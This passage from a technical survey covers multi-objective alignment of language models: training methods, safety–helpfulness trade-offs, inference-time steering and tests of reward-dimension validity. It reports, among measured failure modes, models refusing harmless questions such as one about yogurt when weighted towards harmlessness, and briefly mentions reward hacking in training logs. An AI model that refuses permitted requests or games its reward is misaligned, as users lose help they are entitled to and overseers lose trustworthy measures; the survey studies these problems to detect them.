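MODPO beat plain DPO on both dimensions, while MO-ODPO was much safer but slightly less helpful. A separate experiment trained models on helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness in turn. In that experiment, OrthAlign gave harmless responses 87.3 percent of the time, compared with 58.4 percent for SPO and 56.5 percent for MODPO, with almost the same helpfulness. The harmlessness test consists of harmful requests, so a model can do well on it by refusing everything that sounds risky. The study also proposes a competing method, which is a reason to repeat the comparison before choosing a method.

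### One reward model, three training methods

Training with the same scorer can produce quite different models. Wang and colleagues used their HelpSteer2 reward model to train models based on Llama 3 70B with three methods: DPO, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and SteerLM. PPO is an older reinforcement learning method that trains an extra model to estimate expected rewards, whereas GRPO uses the group average. SteerLM trains the policy to produce responses with requested ratings.

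| Training | MT-Bench (out of 10) | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 7.96 | 60.3% | 32.9% | 39.6% |
| DPO, two stages | 8.09 | **63.3%** | 29.2% | **42.5%** |
| PPO | 8.13 | 56.3% | **33.2%** | 39.9% |
| SteerLM, final version | **8.28** | 59.1% | 29.9% | 39.1% |

DPO did best on TruthfulQA and Arena-Hard, which reward accurate answers. PPO did best on AlpacaEval, where most requests are simple, and SteerLM did best on MT-Bench, where prompts often combine several requirements and a follow-up question.

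Some of these leads mean little, because PPO's 0.3-point gain on AlpacaEval is well within the margin of error and the researchers also used MT-Bench to choose which version of each model to keep. PPO's 4-point drop on TruthfulQA is more worrying. Wang and colleagues suspect that the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions to keep the policy from getting worse at them.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the training method. DPO used the reward model only in its second stage. Its first stage, which produced most of its gains, used human helpfulness ratings directly. PPO used prompts from HelpSteer2, while SteerLM and DPO's second stage used a different set. One disappointing run doesn't prove that a scorer is bad, and a model can improve on one benchmark while getting worse on another.

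### The safety–helpfulness ceiling

Huang and colleagues argue that the trade-off between safety and helpfulness comes largely from the training prompts. When a prompt only asks for something harmful, few responses can be both safe and helpful, so choosing among responses cannot teach the policy to be both.

They sampled 16, 32 and 64 responses to each prompt. On the safety prompts, more than 30 percent of the responses got the lowest helpfulness score at all three sample sizes. This is weak evidence of a ceiling, because drawing more responses from the same model should leave the percentages about the same.

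When the researchers trained a model on the best and worst of these responses, over 99 percent of its responses were harmless, but its helpfulness win rate was 54.4 percent with 16 samples per prompt and 54.3 percent with 64. Training on helpfulness alone gave a win rate of 68.3 percent, but only 30 percent of responses were harmless.

Their remedy, MORA, changes the prompts:

1. It finds safety prompts to which the model's responses are usually unhelpful.
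2. A language model merges each one with a different request, producing several versions. For example, it might combine a question about stealing parcels with a request for help writing to a delivery company.
3. The policy answers each version many times, and MORA keeps versions that draw both safe and unsafe responses.
4. It picks the version with the largest gap in helpfulness score between the best safe response and the worst unsafe one, and uses those two responses as a training pair.

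The researchers replaced the pure safety data with 5,856 such pairs. On the test in the preference-pair table above, MORA reached 96.5 percent harmless responses and a helpfulness win rate of 79.1 percent, scoring higher on both measures than every method in that table. In another experiment, adding more merged prompts steadily raised helpfulness while harmlessness stayed above 97 percent.

This is good evidence that merged prompts are useful training data, but it doesn't show that the original prompts set a fixed limit. OpenAI's safe-completion training made safe responses to malicious prompts more helpful without merging them with other requests. MORA also used new responses from the policy being trained, while the competing methods used existing ones. Comparing MORA with training on the same number of new responses to unmodified prompts would show how much merging contributes.

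If a model has become safe but unhelpful, its developer should check the safety prompts before adjusting the dimension weights again. If nearly all of the prompts should be refused, adding mixed requests is an easy change to try.

### What to log during a run

The combined reward can rise while one dimension gets worse, so the training log should record each dimension's scores separately, before any weighting or normalisation.

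| What to log | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Average score on each dimension | The policy is gaining on an easy dimension and losing on a hard one, as when accuracy fell while responses became shorter |
| Share of responses that break each limit, and the scores of the worst few percent | Safe responses are hiding harmful ones in the average |
| Share of prompts where every response gets the same score on a dimension | The policy has nothing to learn from on that dimension |
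| Spread of each dimension's weighted advantages | One dimension is dominating the updates |
| The multiplier and the recent average cost | A multiplier that keeps rising suggests a limit the policy can't meet, while one near zero suggests the limit has little effect |
| Average and maximum response length | The policy is padding its answers or losing control of length |
| Refusals on harmless prompts | The policy is becoming safer by refusing too much |

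One of the GDPO experiments shows why it is useful to track maximum response length as well as the average length reward. After about 400 steps of GRPO training, the longest responses grew sharply and accuracy began to fall, although the average length reward stayed nearly perfect.

At regular intervals, the developer should also save and read a few responses to the same prompts, with their scores on every dimension. Most of the figures in the table depend on the scorer used in training, so detecting reward hacking also requires a reference score.

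## Setting the trade-off when the model is used

Training against one set of weights gives a policy one balance between the dimensions, but a novelist and a school may want different balances. Training a separate model for each takes a lot of compute. For harmlessness and helpfulness alone, Lee and Cho needed 102 GPU-hours to train models for eleven sets of weights. Four methods use less compute and allow priorities to be changed later: stating them in the prompt, merging specialised models, steering the choice of each token, and selecting from finished responses.

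### Requesting ratings in the prompt

SteerLM trains a model on responses labelled with their ratings, so that a user can later ask for particular ratings. For the first HelpSteer dataset, Wang and colleagues did this in three steps:

1. They trained a model to predict nine ratings, including HelpSteer's five dimensions, humour and toxicity.
2. They used it to label the responses in an existing set of conversations.
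3. They fine-tuned a language model to reproduce each response, given the prompt and the predicted ratings.

An optional fourth step generates new responses with the trained model and trains on those too, but they dropped it because it helped little.

The developer then adds target ratings to each prompt. Wang and colleagues requested a rating of 4 on all five HelpSteer dimensions. When they moved to HelpSteer2, whose responses were three times as long, requesting 2 for complexity and verbosity worked better. The meaning of a requested rating therefore depends on the dataset.

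The first SteerLM also had no way to enforce a request. The model imitated responses that had certain ratings, but training never checked whether its own response to a request for a verbosity of 1 would be rated 1. SteerLM 2.0, which Wang and colleagues introduced with HelpSteer2, adds this check using Bayes' rule:

P(y | a, x) ∝ P(a | x, y) × P(y | x)

Here a is the set of requested ratings, P(y | x) is the probability that an ordinary model gives response y to prompt x, and P(a | x, y) is the reward model's estimate of the probability that y would get those ratings. Suppose an ordinary model gives a short response 20 percent of the time and a long one 80 percent of the time. If the short one has a 60 percent chance of getting the requested ratings and the long one has a 10 percent chance, the products are 0.12 and 0.08. The steered model should therefore give the short response 0.12 / (0.12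 + 0.08), or 60 percent, of the time.

To train towards this target, the researchers sampled ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts from the first SteerLM model. They calculated the share each response should have under Bayes' rule, then trained the model to make a response more likely if its current share was too small and less likely if it was too large. Two rounds of this raised the MT-Bench score from 8.17 to 8.28. But they sampled for only one set of target ratings, chosen to produce good responses, so the result is evidence of better quality but doesn't show whether requests for ratings of 1 and 3 produce responses with those ratings.

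### Requesting weights in the prompt

Some combinations of ratings are close to impossible, such as 4 for helpfulness and 0 for correctness. Weights avoid this problem because they set priorities among the attributes instead of a level for each. MAESTRO, which Lee and Cho developed with Sangdon Park, puts an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" before the prompt. It trains the policy with PPO on the sum of the reward models' scores, weighted to match the instruction.

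Training has to cover many weights, and which ones are difficult depends on the dimensions. Lee and Cho tried three fixed ways of sampling the weights. Sampling mostly balanced weights worked best for harmlessness and helpfulness but worst for humour and helpfulness. MAESTRO therefore changes the sampling during training. Before each update, it tests the policy on eight prompts with sampled weights, finds which weights lead to low scores, and uses those more often in the next batch of 64 prompts.

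Training took 9 GPU-hours. On harmlessness and helpfulness, MAESTRO's average weighted reward was still 0.76 for the reward weights on which it did worst, compared with 0.41 for the best competing method. It had no such advantage on a summarisation task.

Someone asked the model which animals they could hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed deer, ducks and other game. With equal weights, it also advised checking local laws and getting a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer.

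In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) also put the weights in the prompt, but added a second training goal of keeping the average rewards close to the weights. A request for 0.8 and 0.2 then partly sets target levels for the rewards. This makes sense only if the reward models' scales are suitable, because 0.8 may be an excellent score from one reward model and a mediocre one from another. They trained on eleven sets of weights with a single GPU and saw no obvious loss of performance on weights between those sets.

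### Merging specialised models

Rewarded Soups trains one model per dimension, all from the same starting point, and averages their parameters:

θ = Σ wᵢθᵢ

where θᵢ is the set of parameters of the model trained on dimension i. If a parameter is 0.2 in the helpfulness model and 0.6 in the harmlessness model, weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give 0.3. The merged model runs as fast as an ordinary one, but the developer has to keep all the specialised models and merge them again for each new set of weights.

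Training does not ensure that a 75–25 merge behaves like a model trained with 75–25 weights. *Evolutionary Soups* (Kong, Staab and colleagues, 2026) found that using the user's weights directly as merging proportions can give a weighted score up to 24.7 percent lower than better proportions would. The best proportions also differ between prompts, since risky questions need more of the harmlessness model than safe questions do.

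Their method keeps the specialised models fixed and trains a small network to set the proportions separately for each prompt and each layer of the model. An evolutionary algorithm does the training:

1. It starts with 20 random networks for two dimensions, or 40 for three.
2. It creates new ones by mixing the parameters of existing networks and adding random changes.
3. It scores them all on a fresh set of prompts.
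4. It keeps the networks that together cover the widest range of good trade-offs, then repeats the process.

The user's weights determine only which of the final networks the system uses. Because the algorithm never adds the dimensions together during training, it can keep trade-offs that a weighted sum would miss.

Evolutionary Soups had the best average weighted score of the adjustable methods on all three tasks tested, but it trailed separately trained models on the task covering harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. Kong and colleagues attribute the gap to merging, which can only recombine what the specialised models have learned.

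### Steering each token

Guided decoding leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts its probabilities as it writes. For each possible next token, the adjusted probability is proportional to

P(token) × exp(Σ wᵢRᵢ / β)

where Rᵢ is the token's reward on dimension i and a smaller β means stronger steering. Suppose a model answering the wasp question is about to write "pour", with a probability of 0.6, or "call", with a probability of 0.4. "Pour" has a reward of 1 for helpfulness and −1 for safety, "call" has 0 and 1, and β is 1. The probability of "call" becomes 25 percent if safety has a weight of 0.1, 52 percent if it has 0.5, and 78 percent if it has 0.9.

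The difficulty is getting a sensible reward for an unfinished response. In tests on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* found that three token-level methods made responses safer but less helpful than the unsteered model's, as scored by reward models. The best of the three used a scorer trained to predict the eventual reward from a partial response. A coarser alternative is to sample several versions of the next sentence or reasoning step, score each, and continue from the best. This needs fewer scoring runs, but the scorer must still judge unfinished responses.

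Other methods get the token rewards in different ways. MOD trains a policy for each dimension and mixes their next-token predictions, so every policy must run for each token. GenARM trains a token-level reward model for each dimension, while PARM trains a single model that takes the dimension weights as input.

*MATO* (Luo, Vu and colleagues, 2026) requires no training. It runs the same model with and without an instruction such as "be humorous" and compares the probabilities of each token. The token's reward is the logarithm of the ratio between them. If the instruction raises a token's probability from 10 to 20 percent, the reward is ln 2, or 0.69. MATO also gives more weight to dimensions that have received little reward so far in the response. This helps with requests for a balance between dimensions, but it could work against a user who deliberately asks for some to be stronger than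 others.

When each prompt came with four preferences, GPT-4o judged that an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model met all four in 75 percent of responses with MATO, 70 percent with the preferences listed in the prompt, and 43 percent with them left out. A developer should therefore try plain instructions first. MATO did give finer control, however. When Luo and colleagues varied the weights on helpfulness and humour, MATO's trade-offs were spread much more evenly than those from plain instructions.

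*Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats the dimensions as parties that each offer the model incentives to choose particular tokens. Each party gains when the model favours tokens that party values, but the incentives it offers are deducted from that gain and cannot exceed its weighted reward. At every token, an algorithm recalculates each party's best offer until the offers stop changing. The method did much better than MOD, GenARM and PARM on helpfulness and harmlessness, but only slightly better than GenARM when humour was added. The comparison with MOD is uncertain because Chen and colleagues describe MOD as merging parameters instead of predictions.

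### Re-ranking finished responses

Best-of-N only ranks finished responses by their combined scores, so it needs no access to the model's parameters or probabilities. Suppose four responses have the following helpfulness rewards and harm costs, and the combined score is the reward minus λ times the cost. The winner at each λ is in bold.

| Response | Reward | Cost | λ = 0 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
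| 1 | 5.0 | 4.0 | **5.0** | 2.6 | −3.0 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | **3.2** | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.0 | −3.0 | 1.0 | 2.8 | **7.0** |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.0 |

If the system has kept the scores, changing λ only means sorting the responses again. But the system can't return a response the model never produced.

LARA, the method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, sets λ to meet a limit on average cost, as Safe RLHF does in training. The developer samples several responses to each prompt in a small calibration set and scores them. For a trial value of λ, each response gets a weight of exp((reward − λ × cost) / β), and the developer calculates the weighted average cost. Raising λ never increases this average, so a simple search can find the smallest value that meets the limit. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, this value was 0.6. Smaller values exceeded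 the cost limit, and larger ones reduced helpfulness more than necessary. The calibration prompts need to resemble real ones, and the limit applies only to the average cost.

| Method | Cost before use | Cost per response | To change the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the prompt | One training run (9 GPU-hours for MAESTRO) | Same as an ordinary model | Edit the prompt |
| Merging | One run per dimension (19 GPU-hours for two, with Rewarded Soups) | Same as an ordinary model | Merge again |
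| Guided decoding | None for MATO, one policy per dimension for MOD | About two to three times as long per token | Change a number |
| Best-of-N | Training or obtaining a scorer | N responses, each scored | Sort again |

### Testing whether the model follows the request

A good test of control checks whether the requested dimension changes, whether it changes by the requested amount, and whether the other dimensions stay the same.

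He and colleagues tested the first of these with Kendall's tau, which compares the order of the requested weights with the order of the resulting trade-offs. Tau is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Their model scored a perfect 1.00 on both combinations of dimensions tested. Rewarded Soups did almost as well, scoring 1.00 and 0.96. With eleven settings, 0.96 means that one of the 55 pairs was in the wrong order. Tau also does not measure the size of the changes, so a model that barely responded to the weights could get a perfect score.

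Testing whether a score changes by the requested amount requires a target. Suppose a response is rated 3 each for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity, and the user asks for a complexity of 1 with everything else unchanged. If the new response is rated 2.5 for helpfulness, 2 for complexity and 2 for verbosity, complexity has fallen by only half the requested amount. The drops of 0.5 in helpfulness and 1 in verbosity are side effects. A developer can run this test on a few hundred prompts, changing the requested score for one dimension at a time and rating the responses on every dimension.

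Weights don't specify a target level, but equal changes in weight should ideally have similar effects. An example from Kong and colleagues shows how far a system can be from this. They asked how to hack a computer network at three settings:

| Weight on safety | Response | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Advice on attacking the network | 0.91 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | Refusal that suggests legitimate resources | 0.65 | 0.74 |
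| 1 | Bare refusal | 0.30 | 0.79 |

The second half of the range reduced helpfulness more than the first half did and added almost no safety. This is only one prompt, but a developer who saw the same pattern across many could limit users to the first half. The example is also a reason not to let users turn the safety weight down to zero.

Side effects can also appear on prompts unrelated to the requested trade-off. When Lee and Cho put most of the weight on harmlessness, models trained on one of their datasets refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, so the problem showed up only with a different scorer. Tests of a safety setting should therefore include plenty of harmless prompts.

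### What hypervolume measures and hides

Most of these studies compare methods by hypervolume. With two dimensions, each setting of the model is a point on a graph of average scores. That point and a reference point, chosen to be worse than all the results, are opposite corners of a rectangle. Hypervolume is the total area these rectangles cover, counting overlaps once. With three dimensions, it is a volume.

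Suppose a model scores (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1) at three settings and the reference point is (0, 0). The rectangles cover an area of 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, which is the model's hypervolume. A second model scores (2.5, 2.5) at every setting because the weights have no effect on it. Its hypervolume is 6.25, so it ranks higher despite offering no control. Moving the reference point to (−1, −1) reverses the ranking, because the first model's hypervolume becomes 13 and the second's becomes 12.25.

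Hypervolume also does not depend on which request led to which result. If the first model gave its safest responses to users who asked for the most helpful ones, and vice versa, its score would still be 6. Lee and Cho therefore also report the average reward under the requested weights, which would fall if the responses were swapped in this way. Hypervolumes from different papers are comparable only if the scorers, scales and reference points match.

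### When the steering score is also the grade

A method that steers towards a reward model's scores has an advantage when the same reward model grades the results.

| Method | Source of the steering signal | Main grader | Separate check |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | Reward models | The same reward models | Stayed ahead with different reward models |
| Evolutionary Soups | Reward models | The same reward models | A language model judge largely agreed, on one task |
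| Common-agency games | Reward models | The same reward models | None in the main results |
| LARA | Reward and cost models | Different reward and cost models | GPT-4o-mini saw little effect from changing λ in best-of-N |
| MATO | The language model's own probabilities | GPT-4o, plus reward models for the control test | Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked the methods similarly |

A method's measured performance can depend on which reward models score it. In Lee and Cho's tests, Rewards-in-Context, an earlier method that puts target reward values in the prompt, did well when scored by the reward models used in training but fell far behind when scored by different ones.

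The LARA result is harder to interpret. Changing λ had a large effect on the reward and cost models' scores for best-of-N responses, but hardly changed GPT-4o-mini's ratings. The researchers argue that GPT-4o-mini mixes helpfulness with harmlessness, since its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. That may be part of the explanation, but GPT-4o-mini's harmlessness ratings rose steadily with λ for one of the token-level methods, so it could detect at least some changes in safety. The best-of-N responses may have differed less than the reward and cost models' scores suggest.

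Human ratings would help to settle this, but they are scarce in this work. He and colleagues acknowledge that human evaluation would be stronger evidence than their reward models, and Kong and colleagues leave a full human evaluation to future work. For the first HelpSteer dataset, 12 volunteers ranked responses from different models, but only by overall helpfulness. A test of control would need raters to score each dimension without knowing what the user had requested, so that the developer could compare their scores with the request.

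## Testing whether each dimension measures what its name says

Setting the balance at 80 percent helpfulness and 20 percent harmlessness makes little difference if the two scores measure much the same thing. The quality a score is supposed to measure is its construct, and a score has construct validity if it measures that quality. Convergent validity means that the score agrees with other measures of the same quality, for example when a reward model's accuracy scores match doctors' ratings of accuracy. Discriminant validity means that the score does not just track other qualities, such as length or politeness.

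Repeatability is not enough. A bathroom scale stuck at 70 kilograms gives the same reading every time. Several tests help to establish validity, but each leaves something open:

| Test | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Correlate the dimensions | Two names for one ranking, if the correlation is low | The cause of a high correlation |
| Score pairs that differ on one dimension | A score that only follows overall quality | Differences that nobody matched |
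| Train classifiers on a reward model's hidden states | Little, though failure suggests that the information is missing | Whether the score uses the information |
| Edit one quality in a response | A score that ignores the quality or reacts to irrelevant changes | Qualities and edits outside the test |
| Compare a judge's halo with people's | A judge that blends the dimensions more than people do | Whether people keep them apart |
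| Calculate internal consistency | Criteria that rank responses inconsistently | Whether the scorer is right |

### Correlations between dimensions

The quickest check is to correlate the ratings on each pair of dimensions. Wang and colleagues published these figures for the two HelpSteer datasets:

| Correlation with helpfulness | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 |
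| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 |

The correlation of 0.943 between correctness and helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2 means that correctness accounts for about 89 percent of the variation in helpfulness. Such correlations depend on which responses were rated as well as on the qualities being measured. Coherence varied less in HelpSteer2 than in the first dataset and became a weaker predictor of helpfulness. Wang and colleagues think this also made correctness a stronger predictor, because facts matter more when all the responses read well. Averaging may also have contributed, since it cancels some random error and HelpSteer2 had at least three raters per response, while the first dataset had one.

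The low correlation for verbosity suggests that raters did not reward length for its own sake. But correlation measures only straight-line relationships, so it could be close to zero even if medium-length answers were the most helpful and very short and very long ones both rated badly. A reward model's scores also need to be checked separately, since ArmoRM's dimensions correlated with verbosity strongly enough to require a correction.

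A correlation as high as 0.943 between two dimensions has three likely causes. Good responses may really have both qualities, and Zhang and colleagues point out that better responses tend to improve on several dimensions at once. Raters may form one impression of a response and let it influence every rating, which is known as the halo effect. The two definitions may also describe the same quality, as they partly do in HelpSteer2.

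Comparing ratings by different people helps to identify halo. Suppose two datasets have the following correlations, which are purely illustrative:

| Ratings compared | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and correctness, same rater | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Same dimension, different raters | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Helpfulness and correctness, different raters | 0.50 | 0.78 |

When the same person rates both dimensions, the correlation between them is 0.80 in both datasets. In Dataset 1, it falls to 0.50 when different people rate them, so much of the 0.80 came from halo. Dividing 0.50 by 0.70, the agreement between raters on a single dimension, gives an estimated correlation of 0.71 without rater error. In Dataset 2, the same calculation gives 0.78 / 0.85 = 0.92, so halo explains very little of the correlation and the two qualities nearly always occur together. The method assumes that raters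 make independent errors, so it doesn't remove a bias they all share, such as overrating confident prose.

Psychologists call the full table of such comparisons a multitrait-multimethod matrix. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) applies one to personality questionnaires for language models. The study uses human ratings as its main check on behaviour because language-model judges may share biases with the models they rate.

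HelpSteer2 shows signs of both halo and overlapping definitions. Its kappa for helpfulness was 0.791 after filtering. If we treat this as a correlation between two raters, the average of three people's helpfulness ratings should correlate at about 0.92 with the average from three new people. Helpfulness and correctness ratings by the same people correlated slightly more strongly, at 0.943. This calculation is rough, but it suggests that raters' errors on the two dimensions were related.

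Two dimensions may be correlated because they are redundant or because the qualities they measure tend to occur together, and using different raters cannot distinguish these explanations. Comparing strong and weak models makes most good qualities appear linked, so one check is to calculate the correlation between the two scores across responses from a single model. A more direct test, described in the second section, is to write responses that are high on one dimension and low on the other. This can separate dimensions whose scores rarely differ in ordinary responses.

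Language models used as judges can also blend dimensions. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) found that their scores for different qualities of a summary correlated with one another much more strongly than people's scores did. People also differ in how well they separate these qualities. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* that crowdworkers rated the four qualities in one summary dataset almost interchangeably, while experts separated them.

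*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) used factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying factors that could explain the correlations among many scores. A score's loading is roughly its correlation with a factor. In 12,000 judgements by GPT-4o, completeness, correctness and style had loadings of 0.84, 0.81 and 0.81 on the same factor, while safety's loading was only 0.10. GPT-4o may have let a general impression affect the first three scores, but better responses may also have been more complete, correct and well written. Factor analysis cannot distinguish between these explanations.

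Two dimensions can be correlated because of how their scores are calculated. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (Şenol, Agrawal and Liu, 2026) scored seven models on six dimensions, and only 6 of the 15 pairs of dimensions had correlations below 0.5. Its robustness score covers only questions that the model first answered correctly, so it depends on correctness by design. The most distinct dimension, which measures whether consecutive reasoning steps contradict each other, had no statistically significant correlation with any other. But the study covered only 28 combinations of model and benchmark, so it could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

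### Pairs that differ on one dimension

A more demanding test uses pairs of responses that differ clearly on one dimension and are close on the others. The score for that dimension should rank the better response higher, and should do so more often than the other scores do.

Suppose the medical assistant's developer collects 200 pairs in which clinicians rated one response at least 2 points higher for accuracy and rated both within half a point on everything else. The developer then does the same for usefulness and confidence. This table gives invented results, showing how often each score favoured the response that clinicians preferred:

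| Dimension on which the pairs differ | Accuracy score | Usefulness score | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88% | 84% | 55% |
| Usefulness | 61% | 83% | 52% |
| Confidence | 58% | 57% | 54% |

The accuracy score does well on its own pairs and much less well on the others, as it should. The usefulness score detects usefulness, but it is also strongly affected by factual errors, which raters were supposed to ignore under the definition. The confidence score performs close to chance on its own pairs, so its name is misleading.

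The gap between 88 and 84 percent could be due to chance. If the accuracy score alone was right on 20 pairs and the usefulness score alone was right on 12, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. The developer would need more pairs to show that the accuracy score is better at detecting accuracy.

Pairs of responses that differ by 2 points on one dimension and match on the other can be hard to find, so someone will probably have to write them. In HelpSteer2, the gap between a response's helpfulness and correctness ratings has a standard deviation of only about 0.43 points, estimated from the spread of each rating and their correlation. New raters should also check the selected pairs, since some will match only because of errors in the original ratings.

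**The pairs may still differ in ways that nobody rated.** In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained simple predictors that used only surface features, such as length, punctuation and formatting. Given both responses, the predictors picked the labelled winner in 62.4 percent of RewardBench pairs and 67.4 percent of MT-Bench pairs with human votes, but only 54.7 percent of pairs in RM-Bench, which deliberately varies style. Although RewardBench's creators tried to control for length, always choosing the shorter response was right 59.7 percent of the time. A developer should run the same check on matched pairs before using them.

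*Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (2026) describes a similar filter for training data. The filter calculates an attribution ratio for each pair of responses, which is low when one response looks better overall because of its style or fluency, without a comparable difference on the named criterion. Training on pairs with high ratios gave better results than training on the same amount of data with low ratios. The filter would also suit a test set, as long as the scorer being tested didn't calculate the ratio.

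### PrincipleBench and pairs with conflicting winners

PrincipleBench, a set of 487 pairs from the RLBFF study, tests scoring by named principle. Wang and colleagues built it from unreleased human answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a response contains repetitions. The table gives the results for each principle for their principle-based reward model and for the Bradley–Terry model, which is not given the principle. The number of pairs in each row can be worked out from the published percentages.

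| Principle | Pairs | Principle-based model | Bradley–Terry model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes the requirements | 150 | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Accuracy | 94 | 89.4% | 91.5% |
| Includes essential information | 89 | 92.1% | 88.8% |
| Relevance | 59 | 94.9% | 89.8% |
| No repetition | 39 | 100.0% | 89.7% |
| Clarity | 32 | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| Uses the right language | 24 | 87.5% | 83.3% |
| All | 487 | 91.6% | 89.5% |

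The principle-based model got only ten more pairs right than a model given no information about what the test measured. The pairs are not matched on other qualities, and a response that repeats itself or leaves out essential information is often worse overall. A high score on PrincipleBench is therefore good evidence of convergent validity but weak evidence of discriminant validity. If accuracy hardly changed when the test was rerun with the wrong principle for each pair, that would show that the principle has little influence on the score.

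A stricter test uses pairs in which two dimensions favour different responses, because a scorer with a single overall impression must get one of the dimensions wrong. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) is such a test for judges of responses about images. People compared each pair on several criteria, such as logical coherence and conciseness. For 315 of the 425 prompts, at least two criteria favoured different responses.

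The best judges got every criterion right for 32.78 percent of open-ended prompts and 53.17 percent of reasoning prompts. Prompts have between three and four criteria on average, so a judge would get roughly these results if it were right on each criterion 72 percent of the time for open-ended prompts and 83 percent for reasoning prompts. The test was unusually hard because the researchers had removed pairs on which three strong judges agreed about overall quality. The judges were 2025 models such as o4-mini, and newer ones may do better.

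Two of the study's other measures are useful for any multi-dimensional scorer. Both use cases where people prefer one response on one criterion and a different response on another. Trade-off sensitivity is the share of these cases in which the judge also picks different winners for at least one such pair of criteria. Conflict matching is the share of these pairs for which the judge picks the same winner as people on both criteria. Training judges on overall preferences improved their use of visual evidence, but the improvement did not carry over to judging each criterion separately.

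### Probing a reward model's hidden states

Probing tests whether a reward model's hidden state contains information about a dimension. Researchers leave the reward model unchanged and train a simple classifier to predict human ratings from the hidden state. *Probing Preference Representations* presents MRMBench, a benchmark that does this for six dimensions. The harmlessness labels come from PKU-SafeRLHF, and the labels for the other five dimensions come from the first HelpSteer dataset. The benchmark's easy version divides each dimension into two categories, such as harmful and harmless, and its hard version adds a third.

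The table gives the accuracy of classifiers for one of the best reward models tested, GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, and for a baseline that uses the same language model.

| Dimension | Easy: GPM | Easy: baseline | Hard: GPM | Hard: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 90.9% | 80.4% | 87.3% | 75.6% |
| Helpfulness | 71.1% | 66.3% | 71.8% | 64.1% |
| Correctness | 72.6% | 69.4% | 51.5% | 46.5% |
| Coherence | 69.9% | 67.0% | 68.6% | 67.6% |
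| Complexity | 91.1% | 89.1% | 59.6% | 56.1% |
| Verbosity | 82.2% | 79.1% | 63.0% | 61.9% |
| Average | 79.6% | 75.2% | 67.0% | 62.0% |

No reward model ranked near the top on every dimension. The largest gain over the baseline was on harmlessness, and the gains on coherence and verbosity were small.

The high scores for complexity may be uninformative. Five reward models with 2 to 8 billion parameters all scored exactly 90.9 percent on the easy version. That would happen if about 91 percent of the test responses had the same label and the classifiers nearly always predicted it. A developer who uses this test should therefore compare each result with the score from always guessing the most common label.

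**A hidden state can contain information that doesn't affect the score.** Suppose it contains only two numbers, one tracking correctness and the other verbosity. If the reward is 1 times the first plus 0 times the second, a classifier can predict verbosity perfectly from the hidden state, even though the verbosity number has no effect on the reward. Probing can therefore show that a reward model might be able to score a dimension, but not that it does.

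The MRMBench researchers also trained ten reward models and used each to train a policy. On every dimension, a reward model's probing accuracy correlated above 0.8 with how often its policy's responses beat the original model's. This makes MRMBench a promising way to compare reward models. But the ten differed mainly in size and amount of training data, and increasing either could improve all the dimensions together. The result therefore doesn't show that probing accuracy for one dimension predicts improvement on that dimension in particular.

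They then judged which dimensions the reward relied on by measuring how far a new response's hidden state was from the typical hidden states for each dimension. During training, ignoring responses that were far from all of these typical states raised the policy's win rate from 57.3 to 62.5 percent, while ignoring the same number at random lowered it to 54.3 percent. Distance therefore seems to identify unreliable rewards, but it only measures resemblance. A response can resemble harmful ones even if harm did not affect its reward.

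Haldar and colleagues provide direct evidence of a gap between the information in a judge's internal states and the scores it gives. They had two judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, rate 1,600 news summaries, and trained classifiers on a few dozen features of the judges' internal states. The table shows agreement with experts on 320 test summaries, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance and a negative value means systematic disagreement.

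| Quality | Gemma's score | Classifier on Gemma's features | Qwen's score | Classifier on Qwen's features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.500 | 0.681 | 0.590 | 0.683 |
| Consistency with the source | 0.639 | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.694 |
| Fluency | −0.419 | 0.558 | −0.106 | 0.600 |

For fluency, the judges' internal states contained useful information that their scores did not reflect. Part of the reason may be that the rubric required summaries to have no formatting problems, although every summary was in lower case. The classifiers also had an advantage because they learned from the experts' ratings, including how generous the experts were. A developer could first try rewording the rubric or adjusting the judge's scale, neither of which requires access to the judge's internal states.

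*reward-lens* (2026) examines which components of a reward model contribute most to its preferences on different dimensions. In Skywork, which gives a single score, any two dimensions shared nine or ten of their top ten components. In ArmoRM, which was trained on separate dimensions, they shared six to eight. This suggests that training on separate dimensions makes the internal processing more distinct, but the comparison covers only two models.

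### Changing one quality at a time

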